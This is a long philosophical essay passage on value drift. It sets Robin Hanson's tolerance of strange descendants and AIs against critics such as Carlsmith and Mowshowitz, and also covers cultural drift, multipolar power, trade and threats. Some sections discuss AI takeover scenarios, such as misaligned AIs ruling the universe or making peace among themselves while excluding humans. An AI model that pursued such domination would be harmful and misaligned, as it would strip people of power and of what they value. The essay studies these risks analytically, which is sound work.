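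Our ignorance of our own motives is also a problem for Hanson, because if we can't tell which values are fundamental, large changes in religion or family life don't show that the fundamental ones have changed. His favourite historical example may even support Grace. He thinks foragers valued equality, leisure and sexual freedom, that farming replaced these with obedience and hard work, and that growing wealth has partly brought the forager values back, at least outside work. If those values could return after thousands of years of farming, whatever underlies them presumably survived.

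### The ladder of abstraction

According to Lantz, Hanson puts the problem more generally by asking Grace to imagine someone who loves a particular song. This person may not mind if people forget the song, as long as they still like hip hop. Or the person may not mind if hip hop disappears, as long as there is music. Perhaps even music could go, as long as people enjoy something complex, difficult and impressive that gives them room for skill and expression. It bothers Hanson that he knows no principle for deciding at which level of generality to stop.

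He describes the same ladder to the philosopher Agnes Callard in *Future Generations*, an episode of their podcast Minds Almost Meeting. A person might accept that her descendants eat different food as long as they still share meals, or accept different careers, families and stories as long as people still have careers, families and stories. He then asks what happens if this larger structure changes too.

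Anyone who fears machines but trusts her grandchildren faces a dilemma over how broadly to define what she values. If she insists on her own songs, her grandchildren will disappoint her. If she accepts any complex art, her grandchildren will meet that standard, but machines with complex art of their own might meet it too. To justify trusting one and fearing the other, she needs a standard that our descendants will meet and machines will not.

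Grace proposes consciousness, which is the obvious candidate. Hanson suggests that AIs could come with a module that gives them experiences. He thinks buyers would pay at least 5% more for a cook or chauffeur that had experiences, and that the easiest way to make a machine seem conscious may be to make it conscious. Grace isn't sure that anyone can add conscious joy so cheaply, and suspects that some customers would prefer a servant without any. Her doubt seems reasonable, because customers who can't tell a conscious machine from a convincing imitation give manufacturers no reason to make a conscious one.

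Grace also rejects the demand for a principle, because she thinks we have reason to preserve whatever we value. Hanson replies that our choices reveal our values only for options close to the ones we have faced, and that he has no strong feelings about options very far up the ladder. That is a good reason to be modest about futures we can hardly imagine, but a person can be unsure exactly where music ends and still know that silence isn't music. Yudkowsky's short list of sympathy, boredom and consciousness is near the top of the ladder, so the lack of an exact stopping place weakens his thesis less than it weakens the position of anyone who insists on particular songs.

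### Grandchildren, machines and the same standard

People accept that their grandchildren will have different attitudes and practices, yet many of them demand near-perfect agreement from AIs. Hanson considers this a double standard. When he asked his followers about it in 2023, most said they worried far more about unaligned AIs than unaligned humans because humans would still share much more of what they value, but he found they couldn't explain much about why. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), published in Quillette, he attributes the attitude partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a fear of change that ignorance makes worse.

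Mowshowitz accepts that he is stricter with machines and defends this by saying he would also be very upset if his grandchildren differed from him as much as he expects AIs to. He applies the same standard to both but expects different results. Hanson tells Callard that parents do have limits of this kind. Some shopkeepers have disowned children who wouldn't take over the family grocery, and most parents could imagine crimes that would make them reject a child who committed them proudly.

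So the disagreement is mostly about the facts. Carlsmith reaches the same conclusion in his essay on whether people who worry about AI "other" the AIs, meaning that they treat them as outsiders to fear or control. In his reconstruction, Hanson argues that people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill everyone and to create a worthless future, that neither expectation is correct, and that the extra fear is therefore arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group. The argument depends on the claim that both expectations are wrong. Carlsmith points out that Yudkowsky doesn't care whether a mind runs on silicon and is willing to care about AIs that can be happy. He adds that tolerance has never required anyone to ignore a neighbour's desire to murder.

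To support the second step, Hanson has to show either that AIs will be more like us than people fear or that future humans will be less like us than people hope. He expects companies to give AIs roughly human values because such AIs will fit into human jobs and sell better. Carlsmith thinks Hanson doesn't argue for this enough, since a machine can learn to do a human job without acquiring human values. He finds the claim about future humans more interesting, and most of the replies to Hanson concern it.

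#### Past cultures as a sample

Mowshowitz says he would be mostly fine with a civilization that filled the galaxy and had the values of China in 2000 BC. He wouldn't be delighted, because those aren't his values, but he thinks the values of most past cultures would be acceptable, perhaps with some exceptions. If so, values can change a great deal without making the future worthless, and Hanson is right about the first premise but wrong to put humans and machines in the same category.

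Hanson asks whether this means that most random futures are good because most random pasts are. Mowshowitz says no, because his argument relies on specific features of biological humans. But every culture in his sample consisted of people with ordinary, unmodified brains, so it is much weaker evidence about descendants who edit their own motives or exist as software. Hanson argues that even a world of "ems", digital copies of human minds, would grow stranger over time, with no obvious limit.

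#### Converging under the right conditions

Aaronson mentions a novel in which Plato comes back to life and quickly accepts that women are men's intellectual equals. He finds the speed implausible but thinks that after a decade our world might seem ordinary to Plato. Hanson describes a general view he thinks many people hold, that human minds may converge from a wide range of starting points, whereas minds from a larger space would just wander. If so, premise 2 is false, because descendants who drifted away from us could still come to agree with us.

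Hanson replies that AIs will start out here with us, having learned from everything we have written, so they may be on the converging path too. That is possible, but a shared starting point isn't enough. Aaronson's example depends on Plato reacting to new experiences as other humans do, and an AI could know all our books and still react quite differently. The convergence of human values is also only a hypothesis, as the discussion of reflection showed, so appealing to it can weaken Hanson's premise but not refute it.

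#### Gradual change

Aaronson's main concern is speed. He thinks people will accept a very different world if it results from each generation changing by 1%, but that a sudden replacement leaves them hardly any chance to influence what replaces them. He has almost nothing in common with himself at age two, but he identifies with that child through all the selves in between.

Gradual change gives each generation some influence over the next, but it doesn't preserve the first generation's values. If every generation kept 99% of what remained of those values, 37% would be left after 100 generations and 1% after about 460. Those who worry about the eventual result should find this only slightly better than losing those values all at once.

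Hanson adds that AI will also change in small steps, with each version similar to the last. He doesn't see why anyone should care how many years a change takes, rather than how many events the main creatures of the era live through. An obvious reason is that people alive today measure their lives in years. If a thousand years' worth of change arrives in a decade, they will have to live with the result and may have no time to correct it. Hanson himself predicts conflict if unaligned descendants appear while we are still here.

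He also denies that humans would have trouble keeping up. By his figures, the economy now doubles about every 15 years, compared with every thousand years a few centuries ago, and he thinks we could adapt to a doubling every year. When Mowshowitz asks who "we" are, Hanson says he means whoever dominates the economy at the time, so his prediction could hold even if everyone else fell far behind.

#### How pliable people are

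Some people have told Hanson that human desires are less pliable than an AI's. He thinks the difference is much smaller, because culture makes humans quite pliable. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares overlook this because they consider culture minor compared with DNA. The argument for psychological unity does focus far more on genes than on ideas.

Culture can produce farmers or foragers, pacifists or warriors, from much the same genes. But for Hanson's comparison of humans with machines to hold, culture would also have to be able to remove sympathy, the taste for novelty or the capacity for joy from a whole population. The surveys described earlier found that people in very different cultures recognize much the same kinds of values. On present evidence, Hanson seems right about norms, but he hasn't shown that culture can change basic motives this much. Technology that changes brains directly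 could do so.

### Partiality that helps a lineage

Hanson also asks which of our loyalties make evolutionary sense. In *Fertile Factions* he calls a faction fertile if its members tend to carry more of your genes or memes (ideas or habits that people copy from one another) than other people do. Cities, religions, professions and fandoms are all fertile. Natural selection can favour people who support such factions, because helping the faction helps copies of their own traits.

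Favouring your own generation over later ones doesn't help spread your genes and memes, because they should be just as common in later generations. Favouring your own gender doesn't help either, since every child needs a parent of each. Hanson explains these infertile loyalties by saying that evolution gave us a taste for particular fertile factions, and we generalized it to anyone who resembles us. He compares this to the way a drive for fertile sex came to include many infertile kinds.

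His main examples are factions that resist expansion. In one, Earth's inhabitants might forbid anyone to leave because they fear that settlers in space will one day outnumber and dominate them. There are no settlers yet, so the ban protects nobody's genes from a rival group. In another, some parents might want "mirror" children, built from mirror-image versions of the usual biochemicals and therefore immune to ordinary diseases, and others might organize to stop them. Hanson thinks people who oppose artificial minds are making the same mistake, as long as humans don't keep those minds permanently enslaved. Such minds could carry our memes and join our religions, professions and fandoms.

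Suppose 10% of people have some trait, and space eventually holds nine times as many people as Earth, whose population stays the same. If people with the trait are as likely as anyone else to leave Earth, they remain 10% of the total and become ten times as numerous. If they are half as likely to leave, their share falls to about 6%, but their number still grows to nearly six times what it was. If they can't leave at all, their share falls to 1% and their number stays the same.

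Hanson's case for artificial minds assumes that they will inherit our traits. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), his other essay for Quillette, he counts as "genes" whatever parts of us shape our own and our descendants' behaviour, and says that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He considers AIs literally our descendants because we are giving them our laughter, love, music, law and democracy. But one reader of *Fertile Factions* points out that artificial minds might turn out completely alien, in which case supporting them would end our memes instead of spreading them. One reply to the 2013 version of the argument is that we could also call a nuclear weapon our child, but that wouldn't be a reason to treat it like one. Calling an AI a descendant doesn't settle whether it has inherited anything that matters to us, and inheritance is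 in any case a matter of degree.

The same reader defends selfish generations on evolutionary grounds. If a policy enriches your children but ruins the world in a century, your descendants may be the ones who survive to live in it. This is a fair correction, but it shows that favouring one's family can be an evolutionary advantage, which Hanson had already granted, while his claim is about favouring everyone in one's own generation.

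Aaronson's deeper objection is that only moral reasoning, not evolution, can determine which loyalties he ought to have. He also distinguishes wanting your group to dominate from wanting it to survive, and thinks far more people would defend the second. Hanson replies that the evolutionary account could itself be a moral reason. In *For Long-Term Influence, Pick A Side*, he suggests that ordinary morality was, at least until recently, plausibly an evolutionary equilibrium, because associates rewarded moral people enough to make up for their sacrifices. That may explain why people have a morality at all, but it doesn't settle which loyalties they should keep. Sexual desire evolved because it led to reproduction, yet many people use contraception and don't consider it a mistake. Similarly, a person who learns why she loves her own generation or species still has to decide whether to go on loving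 it.

### Whether we should accept what our ancestors had to accept

Hanson often says that our ancestors would have been horrified by us for, among other things, abandoning their gods, neglecting their family lines, talking back to authority and caring more about romance than about duty to family. Mowshowitz thinks most ancient people would get over the shock and endorse most of our values on reflection. He suggests that many Greeks worshipped Apollo for practical reasons and would happily stop once those reasons disappeared. Hanson replies that most people don't see their attitudes to marriage, war or death as practical arrangements, and that arguments have rarely changed those attitudes.

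Still, we are glad that our ancestors failed to stop all this, so Hanson asks why we should stop our descendants. He tells Grace that stopping them would be neither feasible nor fair. If the computer industry of 1960 had fixed what all later computers could be like, the results would have been bad, and another twenty years of thought beforehand wouldn't have helped much.

Carlsmith replies that our gladness that the Greeks left our values alone is a poor test, with the same flaw as judging progress by our own values. If we set in motion a future full of beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would also be glad that nobody had stopped it. He suggests first asking whether the Greeks themselves would, on reflection, approve of having left our values alone. Perhaps Aristotle would, if someone could explain to him what is wrong with slavery. But Hanson can't rely on that answer,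 since he denies that reason had much to do with the change. He seems committed to saying both that the Greeks would be horrified even on reflection and that we should follow their example. Carlsmith calls that a recipe for being horrified, on reflection, by our own descendants.

Even if Hanson is right about how values change, a person can reject the third premise, accept that her distant descendants may be as bad as paperclip maximizers, and try harder to influence what they become. She isn't obliged to lose what she loves just because earlier generations lost what they loved. She can also influence the future without brainwashing anyone. In Carlsmith's example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. If you divert it to a button that creates Bill, who believes in moral duties, you haven't done anything to Sally's mind. Carlsmith remains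 uneasy about this kind of control, though, and credits Hanson with noticing the problem.

Callard cites the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who imagined that humanity becomes infertile and everyone knows that the people now alive will be the last. By her account, he thought that much of what we do would then stop seeming meaningful. If he is right, caring about research or music includes wanting it to continue after us. Grace makes nearly the same point when she asks Hanson whether he doesn't want the things he values to persist.

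Hanson agrees that the infertility scenario is horrifying, but he doubts that people would give up on life. He would also be reassured if aliens who valued their own lives carried on after us. As his reaction shows, Scheffler's scenario can't settle the dispute alone. The scenario suggests that we need successors of some kind, but it doesn't show how similar to us they have to be.

Hanson also compares the question to *Star Trek*'s transporter, which destroys a traveller's body and builds a copy elsewhere. By his account, about half of people expect the copy to be them, but everyone who imagines having stepped out says the person who went in was them. He hopes that people who see how often this has happened in history will identify with their descendants in advance. Callard thinks it is reasonable to answer differently afterward because people looking back know much more. Hanson's comparison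 also leaves out the earlier generations who would not have recognized what their descendants became.

Hanson's acceptance of changed values does have a limit. When Mowshowitz asks how bad the future would have to be before Hanson wished nobody had built AI, he says he would have to prefer that humanity had lived a few more years and then died out. He finds such judgments very hard, but vast uniformity would disappoint him, and he hopes for complicated parts that interact in interesting ways. This is quite close to Yudkowsky's point about boredom. They disagree about how much else has to survive and about how likely a uniform future is, since Hanson thinks no realistic evolutionary process would produce a paperclip maximizer.

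### The warnings about cultural drift

Since 2024 Hanson has spent much of his time on cultural drift, a danger that seems to point the other way. He means change in shared norms that selection no longer keeps adaptive, so that a society can gradually adopt habits that make it less able to survive and grow. He had already told Callard that societies once lived far apart and had different norms, more or less at random. The societies that spread were those whose norms helped them innovate, survive and win wars, and we inherited the results. Now that the world's elites increasingly form one community with one set of norms, nothing outside it corrects their mistakes. His example is the pandemic, when experts around the world settled on roughly the same policies and nobody could try the alternatives he favoured. He too finds war terrible, but he thinks it was one of the main drivers of cultural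 evolution for ten thousand years.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarizes a talk Hanson gave in 2024. He argued that evolution between cultures matters more than evolution within them, as it does for species. In the last few hundred years, the number of separate cultures has fallen sharply, and nearly all change now happens inside the few that remain. Famine and war also kill off fewer cultures than they used to. Individuals can't easily make up for this by experimenting alone, because people who break a shared norm end up worse off even if everyone would do better under a different one.

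The random-walk model used earlier for reflection can illustrate this. Suppose a society's norms start at the most adaptive point. In each generation, selection removes a tenth of their distance from that point, and then random change moves them by a step with a standard deviation of one unit. Their typical distance from the most adaptive point levels off at about 2.3 units. If selection removes only a hundredth of the distance, it levels off at about 7, and if the steps are also three times as large, at about 21. The model doesn't show that our norms are this far off, since nobody knows how strong selection on cultures is or was.

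Hanson (2024), in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, denies that reason drives most of the change in our norms. A defender of modern culture could hold instead that we now improve our norms through argument rather than selection. The panel studies described earlier partly support Hanson, because they found that adults seldom change their minds permanently, but they don't show whether the young had good reasons for their new views.

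*Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes a post in which Hanson writes that his culture's songs, stories and festivals bring him to tears, but that he now sees that culture as broken. He says he will stay loyal to the people he loves, but no longer to his culture's norms and marks of status. In *Robin Hanson*, an interview in The Trajectory's podcast series about what sort of beings should succeed us, he argued that a worthy successor must be adaptive. According to the programme's description, he also warned that without a radical change of course our world order will probably collapse and a more adaptive one will replace it.

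Hanson was still developing the theme in autumn 2026. His *Directed Culture Trials* opens with the warning that civilizations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless we find a way to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. He also remained tolerant of machines. That September he published *Don't Other AIs* and, four days later, *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*.

### Do the warnings contradict the tolerance?

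Hanson tells people to accept descendants with very strange values, but he also complains that values are changing. These positions are consistent if he judges change by whether it is adaptive. He welcomes strange descendants who flourish, and he told Grace that his most confident prediction about our descendants is that they will be adapted to their circumstances. He fears changes that leave a lineage weaker. People who worry about value drift instead judge a change by whether the earlier generation would accept it on reflection.

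| | The earlier generation would accept the change on reflection | The earlier generation would reject it on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| The change is adaptive | Both standards approve | Only Hanson's standard approves |
| The change is maladaptive | Only Hanson's standard objects | Both standards object |

Farming may belong in the top right because of the hardships and competitive advantages described earlier. Hanson tells Callard that foragers who could have foreseen only the hardships would have been sensible to refuse it. The bottom left might include a society whose members have very few children because, after careful thought, they care more about other things.

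Hanson is therefore mostly consistent, but he can't care only about adaptiveness. If he did, he would have no reason to regret the present order collapsing and a more adaptive one taking over, yet he plainly does. He has also warned that groups such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews could come to dominate the world, although their many children are a sign that they are adaptive. His theory of fertile factions partly resolves this tension, because it allows him to favour his own lineage and its memes over others. But then he too wants certain things to last, and he differs from Grace mainly in how much change he will accept before he stops counting the result as his own.

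Adaptive descendants could also lack what makes life worth living. Hanson admits to Callard that competition might eliminate consciousness if minds can do without it, and recalls Nick Bostrom's image of such a world as a Disneyland without children. He is reassured that competition produced love, stories and laughter, and thinks some version of them probably still has a use. Callard objects that something can arise through competition without being competitive now, and that competition has produced many bad things too. Hanson accepts the second point, citing war and torture. Selection will keep joy only where it helps minds compete, and that could change.

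The warnings also weaken his original objection somewhat. The claim that the fragility argument proves too much relies on our confidence that ordinary descendants will be all right. Hanson now argues that the next few centuries of ordinary human change may go badly, and that reasoning will do little to correct this. He can keep his third premise, because a civilization in decline still has some value. But a reader persuaded by his account of drift has less reason to trust descendants in general, and may decide that both machines and human descendants need watching.

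## Divided power and trade between people with different values

People have never agreed on all their values, but they have mostly managed to live together, partly because nobody has had enough power to remake the world alone. The argument for distrusting strangers depends on someone having that power, because its third premise is that a single set of values will be optimized hard over everything. If many people share power instead, a stranger whose ideal future would be worthless to us may never be able to bring it about.

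### A problem of power as well as values

Carlsmith thinks much of the danger in the standard story comes from imagining any agent, human or machine, as dictator of the reachable universe. We might be fairly happy with what our neighbours would do in that position, but our societies are partly designed to keep anyone from reaching it. He mentions checks and balances, incentives, limits on force and shared norms. He therefore suggests treating the problem of AI with the wrong values as partly a problem of balance of power.

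He doesn't find this very comforting, because AI might upset the balance. Dividing power also does little good if nobody who holds it wants anything worthwhile. He imagines a world of AIs that fight and trade, some maximizing staples and others thumbtacks. That world may be better than one with only paperclips, but perhaps not by much.

People who care about love or joy therefore need enough power to protect it, though they don't need to rule. Yudkowsky expects humans to lack even that much power. He thinks advanced AIs would be so much stronger than us that we would have nothing to offer them, and they could make peace with each other and leave us out. The same can happen among humans. Slave-owning societies often had many rival owners, but their rivalry did little to help the slaves.

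### The objection from population growth

Matthew Barnett, who objected that the argument in Carlsmith's essay would make population growth bad for us, extends that objection to AIs. He doubts that he would be worse off among 80 billion agents of human ability, 90% of them AIs, than among 8 billion humans, unless the AIs were warlike, stayed outside our culture or formed a natural alliance against us.

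His main reason is economic. A larger population makes more discoveries and specializes more, so each person's income rises even as their share of the total falls. He would choose an America with the values of the 1950s and four times the income per person over the America of the 2020s.

Another commenter replied that the newcomers' character matters. The commenter said that perhaps 1% of people cooperate only when it benefits them and cheat whenever they can get away with it, that these people already do a lot of damage, and that a population with 90% of them would be terrible. Barnett answered that even selfish people have good reasons to trade and obey the law, because others will find out if they cheat and stop dealing with them. That is true as long as they need other people, but a very powerful agent might not.

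The objection also depends on what a person wants. If 8 billion people evenly divided the 20 billion galaxies that humanity could affect, each would get two and a half, while 80 billion people would get a quarter of a galaxy each. Someone who wants a good life for herself and everyone she knows would hardly notice the difference, since a quarter of the Milky Way contains tens of billions of stars. But someone who values each extra galaxy as much as the last would achieve only a tenth as much, and economic growth can't make up for this once people have claimed every galaxy. So Barnett is right that new agents with other values don't always harm us, and for ordinary purposes they usually help, but he hasn't shown that they are harmless to people who care about how the most distant resources are used.

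### Many rulers instead of one

Suppose Clara has no power, and the world has many rulers, each of whose values on reflection differ at least slightly from hers. In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith defines multipolar value fragility as the claim that if all these rulers optimize the future very hard, the result will by default be worth very little to Clara. He considers two arguments for it.

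According to one argument, the rulers will end up acting as a single agent. Parties who can make binding promises do better by pooling their aims in one merged utility function than by fighting, and Yudkowsky thinks sufficiently intelligent agents can probably do this. The merged agent's values would still differ from Clara's, so she would be no better off than under one ruler. Carlsmith says this is partly a prediction about what real agents would do, and needs its own evidence. Even if the prediction is right, a merged agent isn't quite like an ordinary dictator. If each ruler bargains for what it cares about, the merged agent leaves out a value only if all of them do.

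According to the other argument, the rulers will divide up the universe and each optimize their own part. If Clara thinks paperclips, staples and thumbtacks are all worthless, she gains nothing from a universe with a region of each. Carlsmith isn't sure that agents who share a world would divide it so neatly.

Carlsmith notices that many people still expect to be safer under many rulers, and he considers three possible reasons. First, one of the rulers might happen to share Clara's values. The definition wouldn't apply in that case, but Carlsmith thinks it unlikely. If only a narrow range of values would satisfy Clara, adding a few rulers whose values are poorly aimed at that range hardly improves the odds. Second, rivals might stop each ruler from optimizing to the extreme, so that each gets 90% of what it wants instead of 99.9999%. Carlsmith can't think of a convincing example, and he points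 out that a ruler with rivals still picks the best option available. Third, something healthier might emerge when agents "rub up against each other" than when each works alone. Carlsmith thinks this idea deserves more study, but he can't yet explain why the result would be better by Clara's standards.

The earlier model of music and poetry gives an example of the kind he was looking for. Suppose value for Ben is a weighted product, with a weight of 0.4 on music and 0.6 on poetry. One ruler wants only music and another wants only poetry. If either ruled alone, Ben would get nothing. If each controls half of the resources, music and poetry get equal shares, and Ben gets 98% of the most he could have had, even though neither ruler shares his values or cares about him. In this case value fragility is true, but multipolar value fragility is false.

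The result depends on Ben being content with music in one place and poetry in another. If he thinks every life needs both, neither place has any value to him. Consciousness is probably also needed in every place, because conscious beings in one galaxy don't make unconscious machinery in the next one any better.

Having many rulers also reduces risk. Suppose each ruler fills their region with copies of one pattern, and Clara sees value in a tenth of the patterns that rulers might choose. Under a single ruler, she has a 10% chance of getting everything and a 90% chance of getting nothing. If a hundred rulers choose independently and control equal shares, she gets about a tenth of the universe, and the chance that she gets nothing is about 1 in 38,000. If value for her is proportional to her share, the two prospects are equally good. If it grows with the square root of her share, having a hundred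 rulers raises the expected value from 10% to about 31% of the maximum. But if she sees value in only one pattern in a billion, a hundred rulers will almost certainly leave her with nothing too.

### Gains from trade

So far each ruler has used only their own share, but people who want different things can often do better by trading. Forethought's example is a millionaire who wants to own every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He can get most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because the other collectors would rather have his money. People can also trade for moral reasons. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can agree to start recycling if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved.

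Suppose a group called the locals mostly wants to live well in the Milky Way. Controlling the whole galaxy would give them 99% of the value they could have, and the roughly 20 billion other galaxies would give them the last 1%. A second group, the expanders, wants as many flourishing galaxies as possible and doesn't mind where they are. If each group starts with half of everything, each gets 50% of its possible value. If they then trade so that the locals get the whole Milky Way and the expanders get the rest, the locals get 99% of their possible value and the expanders get almost 100%.

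The expanders can do well even if they start with only 1% of everything. They could trade their share of the Milky Way to the locals for enough distant galaxies to own 90% of them. This would raise the expanders from 1% to 90% of their possible value, and the locals from 99% to 99.1% of theirs.

But the locals could demand a larger share. A deal that left the expanders with only 2% would still be better for both groups than no deal. In a seminar summarized in Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, the computer scientist Mark Miller says he expects people who get only a tiny share from such a deal to fight it because it is unfair, even though they would gain from it.

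Trade is much less useful to the two factions of hedonists who want to fill the universe with different patterns. If each controls half the galaxies and sees no value in the other's pattern, each gets 50% of the possible value. Any galaxy that changes hands is a gain for one and an equal loss for the other, so they have nothing to trade. Forethought points out that people with similar views can therefore gain less from trade than people with very different ones. Two people who think worship is all that matters, but who worship different gods, may each find it easier to make a deal with an environmentalist than with the other.

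Two groups with different values might still find a use of resources that both like. People who care only about bliss and people who care mostly about wisdom could build a society whose members are both blissful and wise. If the groups are equal and each rates this society at 80% of its own ideal, both get 80% instead of the 50% they would get by splitting the resources. The compromise is worthwhile whenever both rate it above 50%. Forethought doubts that such compromises exist for most views on which value grows in proportion to resources, because each view probably has one very particular best use for them.

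How much these views get therefore depends mainly on what their supporters control before any trade. Few people today want to shape distant galaxies, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. Forethought guesses that altruists might be about ten times as common among these people as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, altruists would make up roughly 1% of this group. But great wealth and advice from superintelligent AI could lead many more people to want the galaxies, including for selfish reasons.

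### What trade requires

Some reasons for trade should survive in a very advanced civilization. People may still prefer different places or kinds of star system, and some will be more patient or accept more risk than others. Forethought expects trades based on different forecasts to become rarer, because everyone will have excellent advice. It also expects superintelligent AI to make trade easier by enforcing contracts completely and finding deals that people would miss.

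Trade can't help a person who has nothing to offer, so it depends on power being fairly widely spread. If only a few people hold power, most moral views will have nobody to bargain for them. Democracy doesn't remove the danger, since a majority can ban something it slightly dislikes, even if a minority values it above everything else.

The bargain may also be easier to make now than later. Many people today would be satisfied with a comfortable life, and might gladly give up any claim to distant galaxies. Once they are rich enough to have every comfort, their only remaining desires may be ones that have no limit, which would make them much harder to satisfy.

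### Threats

The ability to bargain also allows people to make threats. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without her. People with good values may also be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of what they own even if nobody carries out a threat.

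If people do carry out threats, even rarely, much of the value of the future could be lost. On many views, bad things count for more than good ones. Suppose a unit of resources spent on cruelty cancels out 50 units spent well. If 1% of all resources go to carrying out threats and the other 99% are used perfectly, the total is 99 minus 50, or 49% of the ideal.

Forethought isn't sure that everyone would agree to a law against threats, which seems the obvious remedy, or that such a law would last. There is little public research on threats, partly because people worry that writing about them makes them more likely. If people can prevent destructive threats, Forethought expects trade to lead to a mostly great future on every view it considers except those on which value is proportional to resources. If they can't, it expects this only on views that set an upper limit on value, add good and bad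 together, and don't give the bad much extra weight.

### How much of its potential the future might achieve

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10% after he encountered some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then settled on 5–10% after studying them in more depth.

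These estimates are personal judgments, not the output of a model. They are also averages, so 7% could mean that the future will almost certainly achieve 7% of its potential, or that it has a 7% chance of achieving nearly all of it and will otherwise achieve almost nothing. The increase is still informative because MacAskill still thinks the best futures are a narrow target. He became more hopeful because he came to think that people might aim at it and bargain their way towards it.

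Forethought uses a rough calculation to argue that even someone who expects little convergence shouldn't try to seize as much power as she can. Suppose she has a billionth of the world's power, and the future is heading for a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if she controlled everything. If she makes herself a hundred times as powerful, which would be an extraordinary success, she still achieves only about a millionth of that value. If people, aliens and AIs would instead all tend to converge, she could probably do more good by slightly improving the odds that civilization survives and flourishes. This is a good argument against a lone grab for power, but it is weaker for someone who already leads a government or a large company and could multiply her power much further.

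### Respect for other people's choices

Bargains and balances of power restrain people who would otherwise take everything, but some people would hold back without them. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith argues that human values include views about how to treat those who want something else. Nice people give some weight to another person's preferences just because that person has them. They also respect boundaries, such as those around someone's body, home and property.

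Neither attitude requires agreement about the best use of the universe. Carlsmith imagines waking up in a civilization of peaceful aliens who use all their resources to make paperclips. They don't suffer, but they have very little happiness. He thinks he should probably leave them mostly alone, even if he could take over their factories and produce something better.

Niceness and respect for boundaries protect Ben from Anna in different ways. Suppose Anna controls everything and gives Ben's wishes a weight of 1%. If she values each person's resources logarithmically, she will give him 1% of the universe (200 million galaxies). If she values them linearly, she will give him nothing, because she values each galaxy more when it serves her own aims. A firm rule against taking Ben's property would protect him in both cases, but it would cover only what he owns.

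Liberal societies rely heavily on rules of this kind. They let people spend their evenings on stamps, noise music or religion, even when something better is possible. Carlsmith says that many theories of what makes the world good are "meddling" by comparison, since what everyone does at home matters under them. Someone who pursued such a theory without restraint would treat other people's bodies and homes as raw material, much as a paperclip maximizer does. Tolerance has limits, and a person may not torture anyone, even at home. But the more differences in values we accept as grounds for using force, the more we must either fight or make everyone think alike.

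To see how much these norms protect, Carlsmith imagines a human sect that arose in the 1960s and loves making paperclips. Its members are honest, kind and hard-working, and they make everyone else richer. Through fair trade, open persuasion and large families, they gradually become more powerful than all other groups combined. They never harm anyone, and other people keep homes and land that are enormous by today's standards, but most of the future's resources become paperclips.

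Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but very different from murder or conquest, because the distant galaxies didn't belong to the rest of us. Competing with the sect for empty land doesn't justify the kind of force we could use against an invader. So if strangers share our liberal norms, we can be fairly confident of being safe among them, but much less confident that the universe as a whole will go well.

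### People who cannot bargain with us

Neighbouring generations overlap for decades and do make bargains, as when parents raise children who later look after them. But a person born 500 years from now can't pay us, vote against us or take us to court, and once we are dead we can't hold her to an agreement. Each generation holds nearly all the power for a while and then loses it. In the reservoir example, a binding agreement would have made both generations better off, but nobody could have enforced it.

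People alive now can bargain for their descendants to some extent. Those who care mainly about the next few decades might sell their claims on distant resources cheaply to more patient people, who could keep them for later generations. But the buyers would be acting on their own idea of what their descendants ought to want, and whoever inherits the resources could ignore it. Unbreakable contracts would prevent this, but only by binding people who never agreed to them. Forethought warns that decisions locked in early could leave later generations unable to reach a very good future even if they tried.

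Dividing power among descendants gives ancestors some protection against value drift. If each culture has an 80% chance of losing something we care about, a single world culture leaves an 80% chance that it disappears everywhere. With ten cultures that change independently, the chance is about 11%. This fits Hanson's worry about the world's elites merging into one community. But if a value is costly, the cultures that give it up may outgrow those that keep it. A summary of a talk by Carlsmith describes a similar dilemma, in which unrestrained competition could strip away much of what people care about, while preventing it could require oppressive or stagnant forms of control.

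Norms may be easier to hand down than complete sets of values. According to Foresight Institute, Hanson said that we keep the peace through norms and laws rather than by sharing the same values, and that relying on them is probably more robust in the long run than trying to stop values from changing. A great-grandchild who wants very different things from us can still follow norms against robbing or killing her neighbours.

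But such norms mainly protect people who are alive. Every generation gains power much as Carlsmith's sect does, mostly without breaking laws, and the older generation has no right to stop it by force. Older people can teach, argue, save money and have children who may share their outlook. Once they die, they no longer have a home or back garden for others to respect. Their descendants could treat one another well and still abandon everything their ancestors loved. Carlsmith says that minimal liberal norms could even permit a world without joy, beauty or consciousness. To prevent that, some people in each generation must care about these things and have enough power to preserve them.
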